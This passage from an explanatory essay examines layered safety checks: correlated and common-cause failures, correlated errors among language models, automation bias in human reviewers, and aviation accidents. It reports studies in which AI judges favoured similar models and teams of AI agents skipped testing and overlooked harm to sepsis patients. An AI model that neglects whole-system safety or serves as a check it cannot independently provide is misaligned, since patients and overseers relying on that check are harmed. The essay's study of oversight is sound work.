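
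Correlation matters even more when failures are rare. If two checks each miss one case in 1,000 and are independent, they will both miss the same case about once in a million. A correlation of only 0.05 raises that to about 51 in a million. The joint rate more than doubles if the correlation exceeds about 0.001, which is roughly the miss rate of each check. By the 3/*T* rule, showing directly that the joint rate is below two in a million would take about 1.5 million cases without a joint miss. Testing the two checks separately takes far fewer cases but leaves the correlation unknown.

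### Common-cause failure

Engineers also look for common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats several checks at once. The causes the IAEA lists are errors in design, manufacturing or maintenance, conditions harsher than the design allowed for, and hazards such as fire and flooding. The IAEA uses the term for similar, redundant components and treats a shared power supply as a separate kind of dependence, but here it covers both. Two AI checks could share training data, an assumption about how pilots behave, or a faulty sensor like those that gave false readings to the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

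The simplest mathematical treatment is the beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s. Let *Q* be the probability that any one copy fails when needed, and let *β* be the share of those failures that have a common cause. The model assumes that a common cause always defeats every copy. The probability that two copies fail together is then approximately

*βQ* + [(1 − *β*)*Q*]²

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure, and the second is the chance of two unrelated failures. Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 demands and 5% of failures have a common cause. The first term is 50 in a million and the second about 0.9 in a million, so both pumps fail about 51 times in a million. This matches the earlier result for a correlation of 0.05, because *β* and *φ* are almost equal when identical parts rarely fail.

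A third identical pump would reduce the second term to almost zero but leave the first unchanged, so the plant would still lose all its pumps about 50 times in a million. Once the plant has two pumps, spending money on better maintenance or a different kind of pump is therefore likely to help more than buying another identical one.

The model is crude, because a real common cause may disable two copies but not a third. Common-cause failures are so rare that countries have pooled their operating records since the 1990s to learn about them. No such records exist for AI systems that check one another in control rooms or courts. Even if engineers collected them, updating either system could change *β*.

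### Separately written programs

Copies of a program contain the same bugs, so running several copies does little against software faults. One proposed solution was to have several teams write programs from the same specification and choose the output by vote. If the teams worked separately, their mistakes might be independent.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. Six programs never failed, and all the others were right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and in a few as many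 as eight did. This was far more than expected if failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

The students had not copied one another, but some had made the same logical mistake, and others had made different mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs. Using separate teams does not make the problem itself any easier, which is probably the most important lesson for AI. The experiment involved students and a single problem, so its exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Voting may still help, but the experiment shows that engineers cannot calculate the benefit by multiplying the programs' failure rates.

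The IAEA considers it very difficult to demonstrate that software-based control systems are free of errors. Designers of new nuclear plants therefore commonly assume that systems using the same software could fail together, and add a separate, different system to do the protection system's job. Sizewell B's second protection system, built from simple hardware, serves this purpose.

### Correlated errors between AI models

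Language models have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did, because developers train them by similar methods on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

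In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They also found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. More capable models could therefore make fewer mistakes but be less useful as checks on one another.

The 2026 results allow a comparison with human checkers. Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, and took the most common answer from three raters on each. The human groups were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors had been independent.

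People were still a better second check than another model. If someone could always pick the right answer whenever either member of a pair had it, pairing people with a model would give 78% to 79% accuracy on the test questions, compared with 74.9% for pairing the two models. This supports keeping a human layer even where the person is slightly less accurate than the machine. But the researchers deliberately chose tasks that models found difficult, so the advantage may not hold for tasks where models rarely fail.

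Nobody has found a reliable way to get that benefit. The researchers tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-model pairing, each with several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

Showing people the AI's work also seems to reduce their independence. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unassisted raters were right 36.7% of the time, while raters who saw three possible answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. Overall accuracy barely differed between the two groups. A different form of help from Gemini brought a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%, although overall accuracy rose slightly. Automation bias is a likely cause, but the comparison was observational and can't confirm this. Shi and colleagues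 suggest testing whether asking for the person's judgement before showing the AI's answer preserves more independence.

### Teams of agents that check less

These calculations assume that *p* and *q* stay fixed when a second check is added. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that this assumption can fail for AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as code and files. They asked either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders to build a program that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team's agents all ran on the same Claude model.

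The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose the data so that no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those of single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

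Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they found it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. In a statistical analysis across the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Agents often kept to their assigned module, which is reasonable for a coder following instructions but leaves nobody looking after the whole system.

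Adding reviewers did not reliably solve this. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and a manager reviewing everyone. They also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one coder responsible for overall safety, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable arrangement added a written safety specification from the manager, and the share of sepsis cases caught was about 32 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team.

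The experiment has several limitations. The two goals conflicted, so a lower safety score partly reflects a choice to save money, not just errors. All the models came from one company, and another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the results less well. The experiment still shows that adding agents can reduce the amount of checking, an effect that a diagram of nine separate slices would leave out.

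### Using one AI to check another

A second run of the same model provides redundancy. It can catch random mistakes, but not those the model makes every time it is given the same case. In those cases, agreement between the two runs would make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Using another company's model adds some technical diversity, but perhaps less than the different names imply, given the correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Functional diversity is more promising. Suppose a language model proposes a new heading for an airliner. Engineers could check it with a fixed-rule program, rather than a second language model, that projects the flight paths of the airliner and another aircraft and calculates the distance between them. The program could catch a dangerous heading regardless of why the language model proposed it. The two systems could still fail together if they used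 the same faulty radar data.

Courts have fewer options of this kind, because no measurement can establish the right sentence. Two models trained on the same arrest records could agree because both reproduce the same distortion. Judges' errors vary at least partly from court to court, but a fault in a shared risk assessment tool can affect every court that relies on it. If appeal judges gave weight to the same score, the fault could weaken their check as well.

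A developer who proposes an AI checker should therefore test both systems on the same cases and report how often they fail together, which can't be worked out from two separate accuracy scores. Measuring this joint failure rate is practical for modest targets. For a target like one in a billion, the developer would also need to argue from the design that the two systems share few causes of failure.

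### When another layer makes things worse

An added layer can fail too. A protection system may shut down a reactor for no reason, and the IAEA requires designers to count such spurious actions as failures. The connections between layers can also cause problems. In some cases the IAEA accepts that control systems will share components, because separating them completely could add more complexity than the safety benefit justifies.

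False alarms are another problem. Radpour calls a false positive "operational friction" and a missed hazard a catastrophe. This comparison is fair for a single warning, but false warnings accumulate when hazards are rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 contains a hazard, and an AI catches 70% of hazards but wrongly flags 1% of safe cases. In a million cases it gives 70 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones. A person who receives them will soon learn that more than 99% are false, and may start dismissing them without looking.

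People may also check less carefully because they trust the new layer. The correlation formula shows how far their checking can worsen before the layer stops helping. In Radpour's example, the person alone misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the person's miss rate can rise to about 67% before the pair does worse than the person did alone. This limit falls to about 37% at a correlation of 0.41 and to 26% at 0.60. With errors as correlated as those of the two AI models, a fairly small loss of attention would cancel the whole benefit.

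An extra check will usually help, even if it is far from perfect, when it uses different information, gives few false alarms and leaves the other checkers' work unchanged. Adding a layer is more dangerous when managers treat it as a reason to relax an old one. In nuclear power, the IAEA does not accept having several levels of defence as grounds for running a plant with one of them missing, and it requires a specific justification for any relaxation. An air traffic authority that cut controllers' training because it had bought an AI monitor would be ignoring the same principle.

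## Human oversight as a check: what people catch and miss

A human check reduces errors only if the person catches enough of the machine's mistakes and wrongly changes few of its correct answers. Psychologists studied how well people do this long before language models existed. People who work with a machine usually do better than people who work alone, but they often miss the machine's mistakes, which the check is mainly meant to catch.

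### What an effective check requires

Suppose an AI system proposes a new heading for an airliner and a controller has to accept or reject it. To check the proposal effectively, she needs information that doesn't come from the AI, such as her own radar display, and enough time to look at it. She also needs the skill to recognise a dangerous heading, the power to stop the instruction, and a reason to use that power. If her managers treat every rejection as a delay, she will probably learn to accept the AI's proposals.

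In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out similar conditions. The overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She must then be able to act, and an action that would reduce the risk must be available. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

When these conditions are missing, approval is only nominal. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can check only 48 and has to approve the other 352 on trust, but the records will show 400 human approvals. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organisations can keep this kind of oversight while reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority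 to question the machine.

What people catch depends on when they check, too. The main danger is that a person who has to approve each decision does so without looking, or that one who only supervises notices a mistake too late. Reviewing decisions afterwards removes the time pressure and can reveal patterns that nobody would see in a single case, but it can't prevent a collision that has already happened, and it finds only errors that someone can still recognise.

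### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that supervising an automated system can be impossible. Earlier experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and less happens as machines become more reliable.

An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead of a person, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

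Bainbridge also noted that engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than operators can, and then ask operators to check those decisions. Operators cannot repeat the calculations in time, so they can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If they have to follow the details, the computer must work by a method and at a speed that a person can follow, which means effective oversight may reduce the machine's performance.

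### Automation bias in the laboratory

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both with a simple flight simulation. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

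Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.2. The students with the aid also followed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Those who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds.

The aid still improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. The students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly and about six fewer on the other 12. The aid is therefore worth using if all the events matter equally, but not if the 12 include a collision.

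In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The second member of each pair shared the monitoring but also had arithmetic problems to do. The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did an on-screen prompt to verify the aid's instructions or training that told students they must verify them. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it did not reduce omissions. This is probably because a wrong instruction gives a wary person something to check, while an event the aid has missed does not.

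Professional pilots are vulnerable too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits similar opportunities for error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers looked for this link only after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming evidence that had not been there, so their accounts are a poor guide to whether they checked.

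In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed automation bias mainly to how people divide their attention, and concluded that it affects experts as well as novices. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to calling such errors "over-reliance", because the term can lead managers to respond with more training, which does not address all the causes.

### Professionals with current AI models

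Recent experiments with doctors provide some of the best evidence on professionals who use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

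Doctors who had the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the harm done by wrong advice but cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without any.

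Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

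Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI showed pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings. The researchers counted only 12 of these as harm from adopting the wrong prediction. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct estimate for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, though it seemed to make the errors larger.

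The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with the radiologists' results. But part of the difference may be real. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

Evidence that only appears independent can also mislead a checker. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors questions about skin disease. After answering, each doctor saw an AI system's answer, which cited medical sources, and could change their own. The system was built on Llama 4 Scout. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions.

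In 48 of those decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. When none of the citations seemed to support the wrong answer, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23. The numbers are small, but the danger is that a doctor who reads only the sources the AI selected is not checking it against separate information.

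### Lost practice and late handover

The people in these experiments already knew how to do the task. Bainbridge was concerned about what happens to operators' abilities after years of leaving the task to a machine. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and so does the ability to recall knowledge quickly. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, and that the next generation would have no chance to learn their skills.

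The loss of skill is likely to matter most in an emergency. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal when they have less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Gaube and colleagues make a similar point about AI and cite evidence of skill loss in safety-critical work, including an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

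Even a skilled person needs time to understand the situation. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must take over from an automatic system may have only seconds. The system can make this harder by compensating for a fault, which hides it. For example, if a pipe slowly leaks, a controller can keep the pressure steady by pumping in more water, and the operator sees a normal pressure reading until the pump can no longer keep up.

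Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, not human takeover. If engineers can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

### When people and AI do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

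Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Most tasks were decisions between fixed options, and on these the loss was 0.27. On tasks such as writing text or making images, combinations gained 0.19, although this could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

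The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 and also beat the AI. Adding a person to a better-performing AI lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer.

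The first two rows of the table show accuracy in two experiments that used the same design and equally accurate AI. The other rows are from the studies by Chanda and Skitka.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Answering questions about skin disease | 71% | 88% | 83% |
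| Responding to events in a flight simulation | 84% | 88% | 89% |

The AI's score for skin disease comes from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report, in which it was right in 644 of 736 decisions and wrong in 92. The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 that the AI got right. Errors therefore rose from 92 to 128, as in the invented example of the reviewer who spoils more answers than he corrects. Someone who could always tell which of the two answers was right would have scored 94%, so the doctors knew some things that the AI did not, but they could not reliably tell when they did.

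More recent AI has not removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. People and AI together again did better than people alone, by 0.53. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI by itself, they did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.35. The AI agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples themselves.

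These averages favour replacement where the AI is better and all errors are equally serious. But they come mostly from experiments in which a person sees the AI's answer and then gives a single final answer. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work tended to do better, though other differences between the experiments could explain this.

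Combining separate judgements also seems to work better than letting people revise their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Combined diagnoses from people and AI were more accurate than those of either alone, because the two made different errors.

The poor averages may also reflect how little chance participants had to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions in which people found out whether their answers were right. When people got explanations but no such feedback, combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback,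 they did better by 0.3, though the uncertainty was large and the comparison cannot establish cause. This explanation is plausible, but learning from feedback is of little use in sentencing, where judges often can't find out whether they were right.

None of this research can show how well people catch rare, catastrophic errors. In the typical study Berger's team examined, each participant saw about 30 cases. If an AI system were wrong once in 10,000 cases, 1,000 participants would see about three errors between them. In some experiments, researchers plant errors so that participants see more of them, but the AI is then wrong in perhaps a third or half of the cases.

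People may catch a smaller share of mistakes when a machine is nearly always right, because they stop looking for errors. But an error large enough to cause a disaster may be easier to see than a subtle misdiagnosis. We cannot tell from the experiments which effect is stronger.

### Oversight that protects the wrong people

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer doubts about a tool's accuracy by promising that an official will check its output, without showing that officials can catch its errors. This problem matters more as such rules spread. The EU's AI Act, for example, already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues favour oversight but accept Green's point that it can create an illusion of control.

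In 2019, M. C. Elish called the overseer's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator who had little control over an accident absorbs the blame for it, which protects the machine and the organisation behind it. The reviewer with 72 seconds per case is in this position, because each approval has his name on it.

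Both criticisms are persuasive where human approval is only nominal. People may still be useful checks under better conditions, but an organisation that relies on a human check in its safety case should have to prove that the check works. It should measure how many of the machine's errors its reviewers catch, just as it measures how often the machine fails.

### Designs that may improve checking

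People can be asked for their judgement before they see the AI's answer, but this does not fully protect that judgement. The doctors in Chanda's study answered first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but people working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

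Recording the first judgement may be more useful if disagreements go to someone else. In Chanda's study, only one of the doctor and the AI was right in 219 of the 736 decisions. Sending those cases to another doctor would have brought 48 of the AI's 92 errors under review. In the other 44, the doctor and the AI were both wrong, and if they had chosen the same wrong answer, nobody would have been alerted. About 30% of cases would need a second review, which a court or hospital might accept but an air traffic controller often could not.

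Warnings about uncertainty also helped in at least one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 doctors trained in AI, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

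The trial cannot show which of the two cues helped. Three models from different families produced the rating, which may be why it worked when displays of an AI's own confidence generally had not. But a green light will mislead people whenever those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

Managers could also plant test cases among the real ones to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. By the 3/*n* rule, a reviewer who catches all 300 planted errors probably misses fewer than 1% of errors of that kind. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers whether a case was a test as soon as they have answered it might reduce this problem, and would give them the feedback that most experiments lacked. The tests would still cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

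Rotating supervisors is a natural response to the half-hour limit on attention, but each new supervisor needs time to understand what is going on. If that takes 15 minutes and a turn lasts 30, half of each turn is over before the supervisor is fully effective. Overlapping turns would help but would require more staff. To keep skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical.

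A dedicated reviewer should be more useful than a colleague who checks while doing something else, like the second student in Skitka's pairs. The reviewer also needs a clearly defined responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the checking to the other. Srinivasan and colleagues saw a similar problem in teams of AI agents, where making one agent responsible for overall safety helped.

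### Oversight beyond the person at the screen

The person at the screen cannot take most of these measures, such as changing the display, hiring more staff or withdrawing a faulty model. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct or stop individual outputs. Systemic overseers, such as the system's developers, look for patterns across many cases and can retrain the model or redesign the work. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual obligations.

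An air traffic controller might reject a dangerous heading that an AI system proposes during a storm. An engineer who reads the logs might then discover that controllers reject a third of the system's proposals in storms, and restrict its use to clear weather until the developer fixes the fault. If the air traffic authority resisted the restriction because it would cause delays, an inspector could order it. The controller protects one flight, while the engineer and the inspector protect later ones, including those whose controllers would have missed the error.

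This division answers part of Elish's objection, because it gives duties to the people who can change the system. It also depends less on constant attention. But the engineer's check depends on the controllers' check. If controllers accept bad headings without noticing, the logs will contain few rejections and the engineer may conclude that the system works well. The engineer therefore needs information besides the controllers' decisions, such as recorded flight paths that show how close the aircraft came to each other.

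Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them identify unclear responsibilities and missing support, but they did not test whether it reduces harm. They also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, and that limits on what these systems can do may need to be set before deployment.

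## How authority is divided in aviation

Airliners already operate under several layers of checks, and the people and machines in those layers sometimes give conflicting orders. There may be only seconds to decide which order to follow, so the industry has to settle the question beforehand, and it settled much of it after accidents.

### The layers around one flight

On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors. The monitoring pilot reads out checklists, calls out a wrong speed or height, and can take the controls. When a controller gives an instruction, a pilot repeats it so the controller can check that the crew understood it. The conflict alarm and collision-avoidance equipment back up the controller, and other onboard equipment warns the crew if they fly too close to the ground.

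Other checks happen before and after the flight. When a mechanic works on the most critical parts, a second qualified person inspects the result. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential incident reports since 1976, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise people for honest mistakes they report promptly. These reports can reveal a weak check before it contributes to an accident.

American rules make the captain the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. But the captain relies on instruments and on a controller who can see traffic the crew can't, so in practice authority shifts during a flight. The collision-avoidance system is the clearest example.

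### Überlingen and the rule for conflicting orders

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) queries nearby aircraft for their height, measures their distance, and divides that distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left. At cruising height, it gives a first warning about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. Two airliners closing head-on at 900 knots are then almost nine nautical miles apart. The two TCAS units exchange messages so that if one instructs its crew to climb, the other instructs its crew to descend.

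On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working two positions alone while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alarm and the main telephone lines, and the backup line was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens but couldn't reach him.

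Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the system was ordering a climb, but the crew kept descending, and the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his own. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

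Either order would probably have worked on its own. The controller's order to descend would have taken the Tupolev below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS orders would have sent the two aircraft in opposite directions. Germany's accident investigators found in their 2004 report that the international rules and the manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Each crew could therefore believe it was doing the right thing.

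In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if a controller says the opposite. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path. Pilots may still refuse the order if they judge that obeying it would be dangerous, for example because the aircraft is about to stall.

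There are good reasons to prefer TCAS in those last seconds, since it updates about once a second, faster than a controller's radar, and coordinates the two aircraft. But I think the more general lesson is to have one agreed authority. If each crew obeys a different decision-maker, the aircraft can collide even when both decision-makers are competent. It would be safer for both crews to obey the same one, even if it were slightly worse.

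The rule gives TCAS's orders priority over the controller's for about half a minute. A pilot still has to carry them out, though on some newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can do so. Designers also had to allow for crews who disobey, so a later version of TCAS is better at reversing its orders when one aircraft moves the wrong way. European rules required airliners to have this version by the end of 2015.

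### One sensor on the 737 MAX

TCAS gave the correct instructions at Überlingen, but a rule that automated systems always override pilots would have been disastrous on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software moved the tailplane to push the nose down when a vane on the side of the nose measured too steep an angle to the oncoming air. It had two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.

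In October 2018, the vane feeding MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had probably miscalibrated it, and mechanics had fitted it without detecting the error. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the co-pilot, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board.

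A different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the night before. They switched off the motor that moves the tailplane and landed safely, but Indonesia's investigators found that the crew had not fully recorded what happened. The next crew therefore took off without a warning that the reporting layer should have provided.

Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise it and respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react when the failed sensor also set off several other warnings, as it did on these flights. According to a 2020 congressional report, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had therefore counted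 pilots as a layer of protection without good evidence that the layer worked, and had left MCAS out of their manual.

Pilots knew about MCAS by the time of the second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crew switched off the tailplane motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had the authority to override the machine and a switch to do it, but that was not enough to recover the aircraft.

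The revised software compares both vanes and stays off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once for each event, and weakly enough that the pilots can counter it by pulling back on the controls. These changes needed only fixed rules, and no trained model played a part in either accident.

### An abrupt handover on Air France 447

MCAS kept operating when it should have stopped. On Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, the automation disconnected and left the crew with a problem they did not understand.

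On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three, but they were all of the same type and met the same ice, so having three gave little protection. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which is a loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

France's investigators found in their 2012 final report that the false speed readings lasted less than a minute. If the crew had kept the nose and the engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would probably have flown on. Instead, the pilot at the controls raised the nose, the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and stalled, and the crew never identified the stall. At very low measured speeds the stall warning stopped, because the computers treated the readings as invalid. It came back when the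 pilot lowered the nose, so the correct response seemed to make things worse. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people died.

The pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Practice would have helped, and so would a less abrupt handover from the autopilot. Some newer airliners can estimate their speed from other measurements, such as the angle of the airflow and the aircraft's weight. This functional diversity gives the crew a speed estimate to use while the pitot tubes are blocked.

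### When the machine acts alone

Waiting for a person to act is sometimes the greater danger. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are concentrating on a target or have passed out after a hard turn drained the blood from their heads. Since 2014, American F-16s have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If it calculates that a crash is about to become unavoidable, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

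In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived towards the ground while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive. By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credited it with saving about ten F-16s.

The designers ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions. The system therefore acts only after an attentive pilot would have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. Because of this delay, it may act too late in a few cases, but pilots would probably have switched off a system that interfered with normal low flying.

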